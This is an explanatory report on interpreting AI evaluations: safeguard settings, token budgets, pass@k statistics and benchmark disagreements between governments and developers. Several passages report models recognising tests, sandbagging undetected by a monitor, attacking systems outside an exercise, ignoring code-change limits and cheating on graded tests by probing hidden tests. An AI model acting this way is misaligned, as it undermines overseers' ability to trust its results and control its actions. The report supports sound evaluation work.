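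CAISI used one benchmark, ExploitBench, in both parts of the report. With the system-level safeguards off, it measured how far each model could get in turning a software flaw into a working attack. With them on, it counted how many steps a model completed before the model refused or a filter stopped it. Anyone quoting an ExploitBench figure for GPT-5.5 should check whether the safeguards were on.

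CAISI added no filters to GLM-5.2 in any test, because someone who downloads the weights gets none. This put all the models on a similar footing in the capability tests, but in the safeguard tests it meant comparing a model without added filters to finished products. That is the right comparison for a company choosing between running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and subscribing to GPT-5.5. It may be unfair to the hosted service run by GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, if that service has its own filters.

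CAISI tested every model with its model-level safeguards in place. Users of open-weight models can remove the trained refusals, so CAISI treats its safeguard results for these models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service. It warns that tests on a hosted service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. A company that plans to buy GLM-5.2 from Z.ai or another host should ask which filters the host applies and not assume that CAISI's safeguard results apply to that host's service.

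Numerical precision can also differ between hosts. CAISI used a version of GLM-5.2 that stores the model's parameters as 8-bit numbers, while the original uses 16 bits. This rounding, called quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seems to serve it to users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks, one of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics, to rule out set-up errors and any serious loss of accuracy from the rounding.

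This is a sensible check that other testers could copy. But both benchmarks use short-answer questions, and small losses of accuracy might matter more in a coding session with hundreds of steps. A company that compresses the model further to fit cheaper hardware should run its own tests.

With closed models, the customer cannot choose the precision the model runs at and usually cannot see it. The GPT-5.5 card does include one relevant warning in its introduction, where OpenAI states that it ran its evaluations "in an offline setting" unless otherwise noted. Most of the scores therefore do not come from the live product.

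### Tools, prompts and budgets

Small choices about how to run a model can affect its scores as much as the choice of model. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt recommended by Z.ai, which specified how to lay out the answer and required the model to state its confidence. Without that prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. CAISI also notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, the public software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It suggests the likely reasons are the instructions, the agent software and the token limit.

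UK AISI deliberately sets a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task in the tests it uses to track cyber progress over time, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for it to measure the trend. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed it. The results with the largest token budget are the most relevant to an official worried about well-funded attackers. A buyer who pays by the token might get less from the model than those results suggest.

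A single setting can move a model across a threshold, as it did with GPT-5.5 Pro. Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, but it does more computing in parallel before it answers. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could affect the risk. On an earlier run of the biological know-how test described above, GPT-5.5 scored below the 80% expert baseline with refusals excluded, while Pro scored 81.67%. On a set of biochemistry questions, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and Pro 39.26%. Because the two share a model, GPT-5.5's results are a reasonable basis for predicting what Pro will refuse, but they are much weaker evidence of its capabilities.

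The instructions about when to ask permission may be the most important setting for a company deploying an agent. OpenAI supplies a confirmation policy that specifies which actions need the user's approval, and developers can replace it with their own. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports results with and without this policy on deliberately difficult office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, caused an unwanted outcome, such as a data leak or an unauthorised purchase, 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it. For GPT-6 Astra the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%, so the newer model depended much less on the policy. A company that writes its own policy cannot rely on the lower figure for either model.

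Developers sometimes get their own settings wrong. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks 19 days after publishing the system card, because it had misconfigured the original tests.

### When a model recognises a test

A tester with the right checkpoint, safeguards, servers and settings may still not see how a model will behave in deployment, because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually look for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research found moderate or stronger signs of it in 22.1% of GPT-5.5 samples. The rate was 17.3% for a pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3-Codex.

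If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a low rate of bad behaviour in testing may not predict how it will behave in deployment. Apollo, for example, gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50% on a test, to see whether it would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. The model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. Its reasoning showed moderate or stronger awareness of a test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% without the incentive, and in some samples it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. The model may have answered honestly because it is honest, or because it recognised the test.

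Evaluators independent of the developer face the same problem, because the clues are in the test itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, government researchers Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. They also examined whether the models could tell tests from deployment and how likely they were to do so. This distinction matters for Apollo's percentages, which count only cases where a model wrote down its suspicion. A model might recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting any differently.

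Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Its reasoning often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If the model attacked only when it knew the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of real danger.

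UK AISI was cautious about that explanation. According to OpenAI, the institute pointed out that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in real incidents. Even if a model takes such actions only when it believes nothing is real, it could still take them in deployment if that belief is sometimes false. The institute was running further experiments to find out how much the suspicion affected Astra's actions.

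Verbalised awareness of being tested is increasing. Apollo found it in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples, against 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Apollo had earlier measured 22.1% for GPT-5.5, so readers should compare these rates only within one round of testing. Because awareness was high and Apollo had only three days for its tests, it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored much like contaminated ones.

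Capability results can also be affected, because a model that recognises a test could hide what it can do. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The model was following instructions, so this does not show that it would underperform by choice. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance if the model attempted it.

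### Tests on real traffic

One response is to test models on requests that real users have already made, which contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented scenarios do. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated, for example, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break its harassment policy before any filtering. Government reports can't provide a figure like this for ordinary use, because only the developer has these conversations in large numbers.

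The estimates are still rough. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies from past traffic, the rates differed from those in the original conversations, even though the model was the same. OpenAI calls the method experimental and acknowledges that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. User behaviour also changes over time, and people may ask a more capable model to do things they never asked the previous one to do.

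OpenAI applied the same idea to coding agents, using past tasks from its own staff. An agent changes files and calls other programs, so OpenAI built a simulator that imitates those programs' responses. When another model was asked to pick out the original session from the simulated one, it chose correctly 52.5% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all of the problems were minor. It was more likely to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on which code it could change, and to act when the user had only asked a question. This is some of the most useful evidence in the card for the company with the coding agent.

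The results depend on the monitor that labels the sessions. OpenAI tested how well the monitor would handle new kinds of misbehaviour by removing categories from the monitor's instructions one at a time. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a moderate rating, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. Human reviewers at OpenAI mainly looked at cases the monitor had rated as serious, so they could have missed a new kind of problem.

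Models can still show evaluation awareness when tested on real tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. After OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model expressed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes it less likely that awareness explains Astra's better record, although either model may have suspected a test in the remaining tasks without saying so.

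The tasks also came from OpenAI's own employees, working in OpenAI's systems. The company treats the results as evidence about risk in its internal use of the model and warns against reading them as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

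## What the scores mean

The cybersecurity part of the GPT-5.5 card gives very different success rates from OpenAI, UK AISI and Irregular, such as 10% on one of UK AISI's cyber ranges and 93% on OpenAI's simulated networks. The tasks differ in difficulty and in how a success is counted. Some figures show how often an attempt succeeds, while others show whether the model succeeded at least once in five, twelve or sixteen attempts. Readers have to put the figures on the same basis before comparing them.

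### One success in many attempts

The usual notation is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, which testers normally estimate by averaging several. OpenAI reports GPT-5.5's main cyber results in these forms:

| Test | Result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges | Close to the maximum | pass@12, from 16 attempts |
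| OpenAI's simulated networks | 14 of 15 (93%) | At least one success in 16 attempts |
| UK AISI's expert tasks | 90.5% ± 12.9 | pass@5 |
| UK AISI's expert tasks | 66.7% ± 15.9 | pass@1 |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | 7 of 11 (64%) | At least one success, number of attempts not stated |
| Irregular's long attack scenarios | 26% | Average success rate |

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting through a simulated network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails a single attempt with probability 0.95 and all 16 with probability 0.95¹⁶, or about 0.44. It therefore has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, which OpenAI would record as a pass. In general, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.

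| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 5 | In 12 | In 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 56% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 81% |
| 25% | 76% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A pass on one of OpenAI's networks could thus come from a model that nearly always succeeds or from one that nearly always fails. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts at UK AISI's The Last Ones, which would count as a pass under OpenAI's rule. The difference between 93% on OpenAI's networks and 10% on The Last Ones therefore doesn't by itself show that OpenAI's networks are easier.

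Luck can also turn a pass into a fail. On a scenario called Firewall Evasion, GPT-5.3-Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed and GPT-5.5 passed. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all 16 attempts about 19% of the time, so GPT-5.4 may have been unlucky, or it may have been worse at that task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. OpenAI could help readers decide between these explanations by publishing the number of successes out of 16 for each scenario.

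Requiring more than one success would also help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as able to solve a task only if it succeeds in at least two of five attempts, to rule out lucky one-off successes. If OpenAI required at least two successes in 16 attempts, a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 19% of the time instead of 56%.

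OpenAI made 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". The usual way to estimate pass@12 from 16 attempts is to average over every possible choice of 12. A challenge that the model solved only once would score 75%, because the successful attempt appears in three quarters of those choices. If "best set" means that OpenAI picked the 12 most successful attempts, the same challenge would score 100%. The difference hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which had saturated the test (scored too high for it to measure further improvement). For GPT-5.6, OpenAI switched to 63 harder challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol saturated those too, at 96.7%.

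### Averages and solved tasks

The formula assumes that every task is equally hard, which is rarely true. If GPT-5.5 had a 66.7% chance of solving each of UK AISI's expert tasks on any attempt, it would on average solve 99.6% of them at least once in five attempts (pass@5). Its actual pass@5 was 90.5%, so a few tasks must have been much harder for it than the rest. The percentages and error margins fit a set of 21 tasks, of which the model solved 19 at least once and failed two on every attempt.

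Irregular's average success rates are more useful when read with the number of scenarios each model solved. GPT-5.5 averaged 26% over 11 scenarios but never solved four of them, so it averaged about 41% on the seven it did solve. GPT-5.4 averaged 9% and solved five scenarios, so it averaged about 20% on those. The newer model solved more scenarios and also succeeded more consistently on the ones it could solve. Most of the improvement is not visible from the counts alone, which are 7 of 11 for GPT-5.5 and 5 of 11 for GPT-5.4.

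Comparing different measures can reverse the order of two models. UK AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five attempts per task. The comparable figure for GPT-5.5 is its pass@1, which was 66.7% according to OpenAI and 71.4% according to UK AISI. Mythos Preview was therefore slightly ahead, by less than the margin of error, but comparing its score with GPT-5.5's 90.5% would put it well behind. The GPT-5.6 card complicates the comparison by giving UK AISI's expert-task score for GPT-5.5 as 85.0%, without stating whether this is pass@1 or pass@5, or whether the tasks or the token limit had changed.

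Pass@k is the better measure for an official who wants to know whether an attack is possible at all, because attackers can keep trying and can usually tell when they have succeeded. Pass@1 matters more where failed attempts have consequences. OpenAI uses pass@1 for CVE-Bench, the test on real web vulnerabilities, partly because defenders may detect repeated attempts.

The company with the coding agent should also prefer pass@1, because its staff will normally get one version of the work and may not be able to tell whether it is right. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to a question and scored the best one. When they instead scored only the first or last answer, and gave the models no feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse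 one.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and tries to get from reconnaissance to full takeover. The network has common weaknesses, such as unpatched software, misconfigured systems and reused passwords.

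The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It was also designed with a route to the end, which a real attacker could not count on. UK AISI therefore takes a completed run as evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access and told it to attack.

The table gives the results as testers first reported them, with intervals calculated from the counts. A dash means the text gave no average.

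| Model | Reported | Completed | Exact 95% interval | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5, in OpenAI's card | April 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's card | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% | – |
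| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 17 |

AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI reported 2 of 10 in July. The two counts may share some attempts, so adding them together could count those attempts twice. Both are consistent with a model that succeeds about a fifth of the time.

By the summer, the range was becoming less useful for telling the best models apart. UK AISI has since built other ranges, including Zero Energy, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved on every run. Doing Life, a range of intermediate difficulty, has 23 steps, with antivirus software on every machine and older, weaker protocols switched off. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it but reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 reached that step once.

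### What ten attempts can show

An exact interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a count of successes. For 1 success in 10, the lower limit is the rate at which one or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives 0.3%. The upper limit is the rate at which one success or none would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 45%. Exact intervals tend to be slightly wider than necessary, but they work for small counts, where the more familiar "plus or minus" margin can be unreliable. For example, UK AISI's 90.5% ± 12.9 extends past 100%, while an exact interval for 19 of 21 tasks, which is also 90.5%, runs from 70% to 99%.

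With ten attempts, even large differences between models may be due to chance. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as theirs, 3 completions to 1, would appear in 58% of such comparisons. If the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the rise from 3 to 6 would appear in 37%. For GPT-5.6 Sol's 7 completions against GPT-5.5's 2 in OpenAI's July card, the figure is 7%, just above the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Other evidence supports the ranking in each case, but the completion counts alone do not establish it.

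Step counts are more informative than completion counts because they include progress made in failed attempts. An attempt that reaches step 31 suggests more danger than one that stops at step 3, even if both fail. Opus 4.6 and a much weaker model might both score 0 of 10, even though Opus 4.6 got halfway through the attack on average. On Doing Life, completion counts alone would show no difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

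Much of the difference between Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps and Kimi K3's 17 comes from completed runs. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps three times, and its seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Kimi K3's nine failed attempts averaged about 15, so the two models got almost equally far when they failed. The averages are also hard to interpret because the steps vary in difficulty and many attempts may get stuck at the same one.

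It can also be unclear why a model got stuck. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes GLM-5.2 as keeping pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling. The model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks, both because of this ambiguity and because it has few ranges. But only eight of the 70 short tasks it used to compare the models are at expert level, so each of those eight is worth 12.5 percentage points of the expert-level score.

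More attempts would narrow the intervals, and they are not very expensive. AISI estimates that one full-length run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so a hundred would cost about $8,500. With 30 successes in 100 runs, the interval would shrink from 7–65% to 21–40%. Time may be a bigger constraint than money, especially before a release, and newer models can cost more per token. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model could reasonably ask for the extra runs.

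A small sample can be enough to show a large difference. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) included ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Its 41 vulnerabilities come from V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. At the last stage, arbitrary code execution, the attacker can run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but reached the last stage on none of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

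Kimi K3 completed attacks on 0 of 41 vulnerabilities, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0% to 8.6%. It could therefore have some ability to write a complete attack, but its true rate on similar vulnerabilities is very unlikely to be close to the leading models' 49%. All 41 vulnerabilities are in one piece of software, so the 8.6% upper limit does not carry over to other targets. A single overall score would have hidden the most important finding about Kimi K3, that it made partial progress on many attacks but finished none.

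Scores on the same benchmark can also be based on different numbers of attempts. When OpenAI runs ExploitBench, it gives the model five attempts at each vulnerability and credits it with every stage it reached in any of them. Anyone comparing OpenAI's score with one from a government report should check that the government evaluators used the same rule.

### Token budgets

Each attempt ends when the model solves the task, gives up or runs out of tokens. The token budget usually covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. A long attempt uses tokens quickly because the model rereads much of its earlier work at each step.

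The token budget can determine whether a tester sees an ability at all. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported 0 of 10 for each model, which would have been accurate for that budget but badly misleading about the threat.

The same effect is smaller on shorter tasks. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an AISI study with Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks became solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain costs more. Even so, an average attempt cost only around $10, and the most expensive cost under $60. Officials should be more concerned with what a model could do for an attacker willing to pay that much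 for one attempt than with a score from a cheaper test.

Token budgets also affect estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI measures this by the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI found that models tend to need more tokens for tasks that take people longer, so a tight budget cuts off the longest tasks first. It also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is.

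A score is a lower bound on ability if performance was still rising when the token budget ran out. McFadyen and colleagues check for this by dividing the improvement over the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, which gives the rate of improvement per tenfold increase. If a model scored 57% with 25 million tokens and 60% with 50 million, it was still gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase. They treat anything below 1 point as a sign that the model had levelled off. Readers can do the same calculation with any published chart of scores against tokens.

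By this standard, all ten models examined on UK AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it could not complete any more steps, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had because it was already completing most of them. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit in April, so its 3 of 10 probably underestimated what it could do with more tokens, unlike the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10.

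Larger token budgets do not always raise scores much. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, scores on a set of hard mathematics problems rose by about 12 points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. A company buying a coding agent may therefore gain little by paying for more tokens, although the researchers used one simple set-up and a better one might gain more.

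Developers' scores are lower bounds too. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that different scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work, could bring out behaviour that neither its own tests nor its partners' revealed. The GPT-5.5 card also gives no token limit for OpenAI's tests on simulated networks. GPT-5.5 failed only one scenario, which involved forging a security certificate. It may have lacked the ability, or it may have run out of tokens.

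A model's failure to carry out an attack is limited evidence of safety, because even many failures don't prove that it can't, while a single success proves that it can. OpenAI ruled out the Critical level for GPT-5.5 partly because the model's attacks on hardened software failed. Those attempts used a large amount of computing, so they are more informative than a short test would have been, but a better-funded or more skilled attacker might still have done better.

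### Cheating

Limited budgets make scores too low, but cheating can make them too high. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by UK AISI in July 2026, reports how often models break the rules of AISI's cyber tests. Every model examined sometimes tried to cheat, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

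The rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Each of the five models had 475 runs, which gives a margin of roughly 3 points either way, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 12.6% is not clearly different from GPT-5.5's rate. AISI found these cases with an automated monitor that may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher. The rates also include failed attempts, which do not change the score.

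AISI has people review the transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run, to keep successful cheating out of its published results. It states that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in any result it has published. This assurance is useful, but it depends on the reviewers recognising cheating when they see it. Asking the models did not reliably reveal cheating, and their reasoning often contained no mention of it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took unauthorised actions during tests on a range, some of them with misconfigured instructions. After discovering this, the institute began in August to check past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

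Undetected cheating distorts scores most when a single success across several attempts counts as a pass. Suppose a model cannot solve a task honestly but cheats without being caught in 1% of attempts. Its average success rate would be only 1%, but with 16 attempts it would have a 15% chance of a false pass. OpenAI's description of its simulated networks does not mention checking passes for cheating, so readers should ask whether this was done before relying on a scenario that a model passed for the first time.

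Cheating made one outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol almost unusable. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some cases, the model included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

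METR's estimate depended almost entirely on what it did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

None of these ways of scoring cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most useful for finding the model's limits.

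METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. OpenAI repeats that judgement in the GPT-5.6 card but does not give the figures. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based that conclusion instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

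## When government and developer results disagree

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation about a week later. CAISI wrote that, by DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so the two organisations seemed to disagree by half a year.

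DeepSeek had claimed less than that. The company writes in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), that the model's reasoning falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that it trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, the model approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old. CAISI inferred the two-month figure from DeepSeek's scores, so the two organisations' stated conclusions differ by two to five months, not six.

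### How CAISI turns scores into a ranking

CAISI's estimate relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. CAISI treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as a question. The chance that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Models do not all have to attempt the same tasks, so CAISI could rank GPT-5.4 mini even though technical problems spoiled its run on one benchmark.

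The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds that a model solves a task are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on every task. CAISI converts ability to a scale labelled "Elo", after the chess rating system, on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten.

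DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds of success by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds would be about 14 to 1, a success rate of 93%. On a task that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99% of the time. The same gap in ability produces a difference of 43 percentage points on the first task and 9 on the second.

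These figures apply to single tasks, not whole benchmarks. Suppose DeepSeek solves half the tasks in a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, for a score of 46%. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times the odds of solving each task, it would score about 61%, well short of 93%, because most tasks are either easy for both models or very hard for both.

Each of the two ability scores has a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, or 11 to 18 times the odds, so chance can't explain much of the dispute. But GPT-5.5 came out in the same week as V4 Pro, so DeepSeek could not have included it in its comparisons. V4 Pro's gap to Opus 4.6, which scored 999, is 199 points, or about 3 times the odds.

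The intervals also leave out a bigger uncertainty about whether CAISI chose the right tasks. In July, UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and gave the estimate a wider interval. But no interval can show whether writing exploits for one browser engine represents cyber ability in general.

CAISI's formula also gives each model a single ability score, so a model with a higher score should do better on every task, apart from luck. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* treats a model that fails easy questions while passing much harder ones as a warning sign that this assumption has failed. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each test-taker four abilities, since some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models. CAISI chose the single-ability version because it was simple and predicted results well. Its parent agency, NIST,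 has published research recommending explicit statistical models of this general kind, which estimate the difficulty of individual questions.

### Where the scores diverge

CAISI reported these scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 90 | 100 |
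| PUMaC 2024 (the same) | Public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (the same) | Public | 96 | 94 | 92 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad and research science) | Public | 74 | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | Public | 74 | 79 | 73 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning puzzles) | Semi-private | 46 | 63 | – | 79 |
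| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44 | 60 | 41 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture-the-flag challenges) | Public | 32 (partly estimated) | 46 | 32 | 71 |

GPT-5.5 averages 92% and DeepSeek 88% on the first six benchmarks, but they average 76% and 41% on the last three. Nearly all of the disagreement about how far DeepSeek lags comes from those last three.

The comparison with Opus 4.6 is more informative because CAISI says DeepSeek matches that model on DeepSeek's own data. DeepSeek is slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the first six benchmarks, 88% to 87%, and 16 points behind on the last three. CAISI's table therefore supports both conclusions, depending on which benchmarks one considers.

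### Possible explanations

Ceiling effects explain part of the pattern. DeepSeek gets only 3 or 4% of the questions wrong on the three mathematics tests, so no rival could beat it by more than 3 or 4 points. The OTIS test has 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points. Such tests can no longer rank strong models. But a ceiling shrinks differences without reversing them, so it cannot explain why DeepSeek does as well as Opus 4.6 on the public tests overall. DeepSeek is also within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, although both tests leave room for higher scores. In CAISI's later results, Mythos Preview scored 83% on FrontierScience and 90% on SWE-Bench Verified.

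Contamination is the explanation that would damage DeepSeek most. It would make DeepSeek's score fall more than its rivals' when the questions are private, and the two software tests allow a rough check. From SWE-Bench Verified to PortBench, DeepSeek's score falls by 30 points, Opus 4.6's by 19, GPT-5.5's by 3, and that of GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model from OpenAI, by 32. Either contamination affected both DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 mini, or PortBench requires an ability that both lack. The second seems at least as likely, since rewriting a whole program in another language is a different job from fixing one fault.

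The CTF-Archive-Diamond results also fit poorly with the contamination theory, because DeepSeek gained no visible advantage from the questions being public. CAISI describes CTF-Archive-Diamond as a public benchmark, built from 285 challenges on a platform run by Arizona State University. It nonetheless has the largest gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, at 39 points.

There is better evidence for a general difference between public and private tests. *How far behind are open models* examines 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually 5 points apart, and measures how many months after the first closed model the first open-weight model reached each threshold. Open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. The analysis suggests that developers of open models are failing to filter out test questions,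 tuning their models to the tests, or both.

The analysis acknowledges weaknesses in that evidence. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own cloud servers. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and ARC's puzzles have passed through developers' interfaces, so closed models may have had some advantage on both. All three reasoning benchmarks in the study are private, which makes it hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of subject matter.

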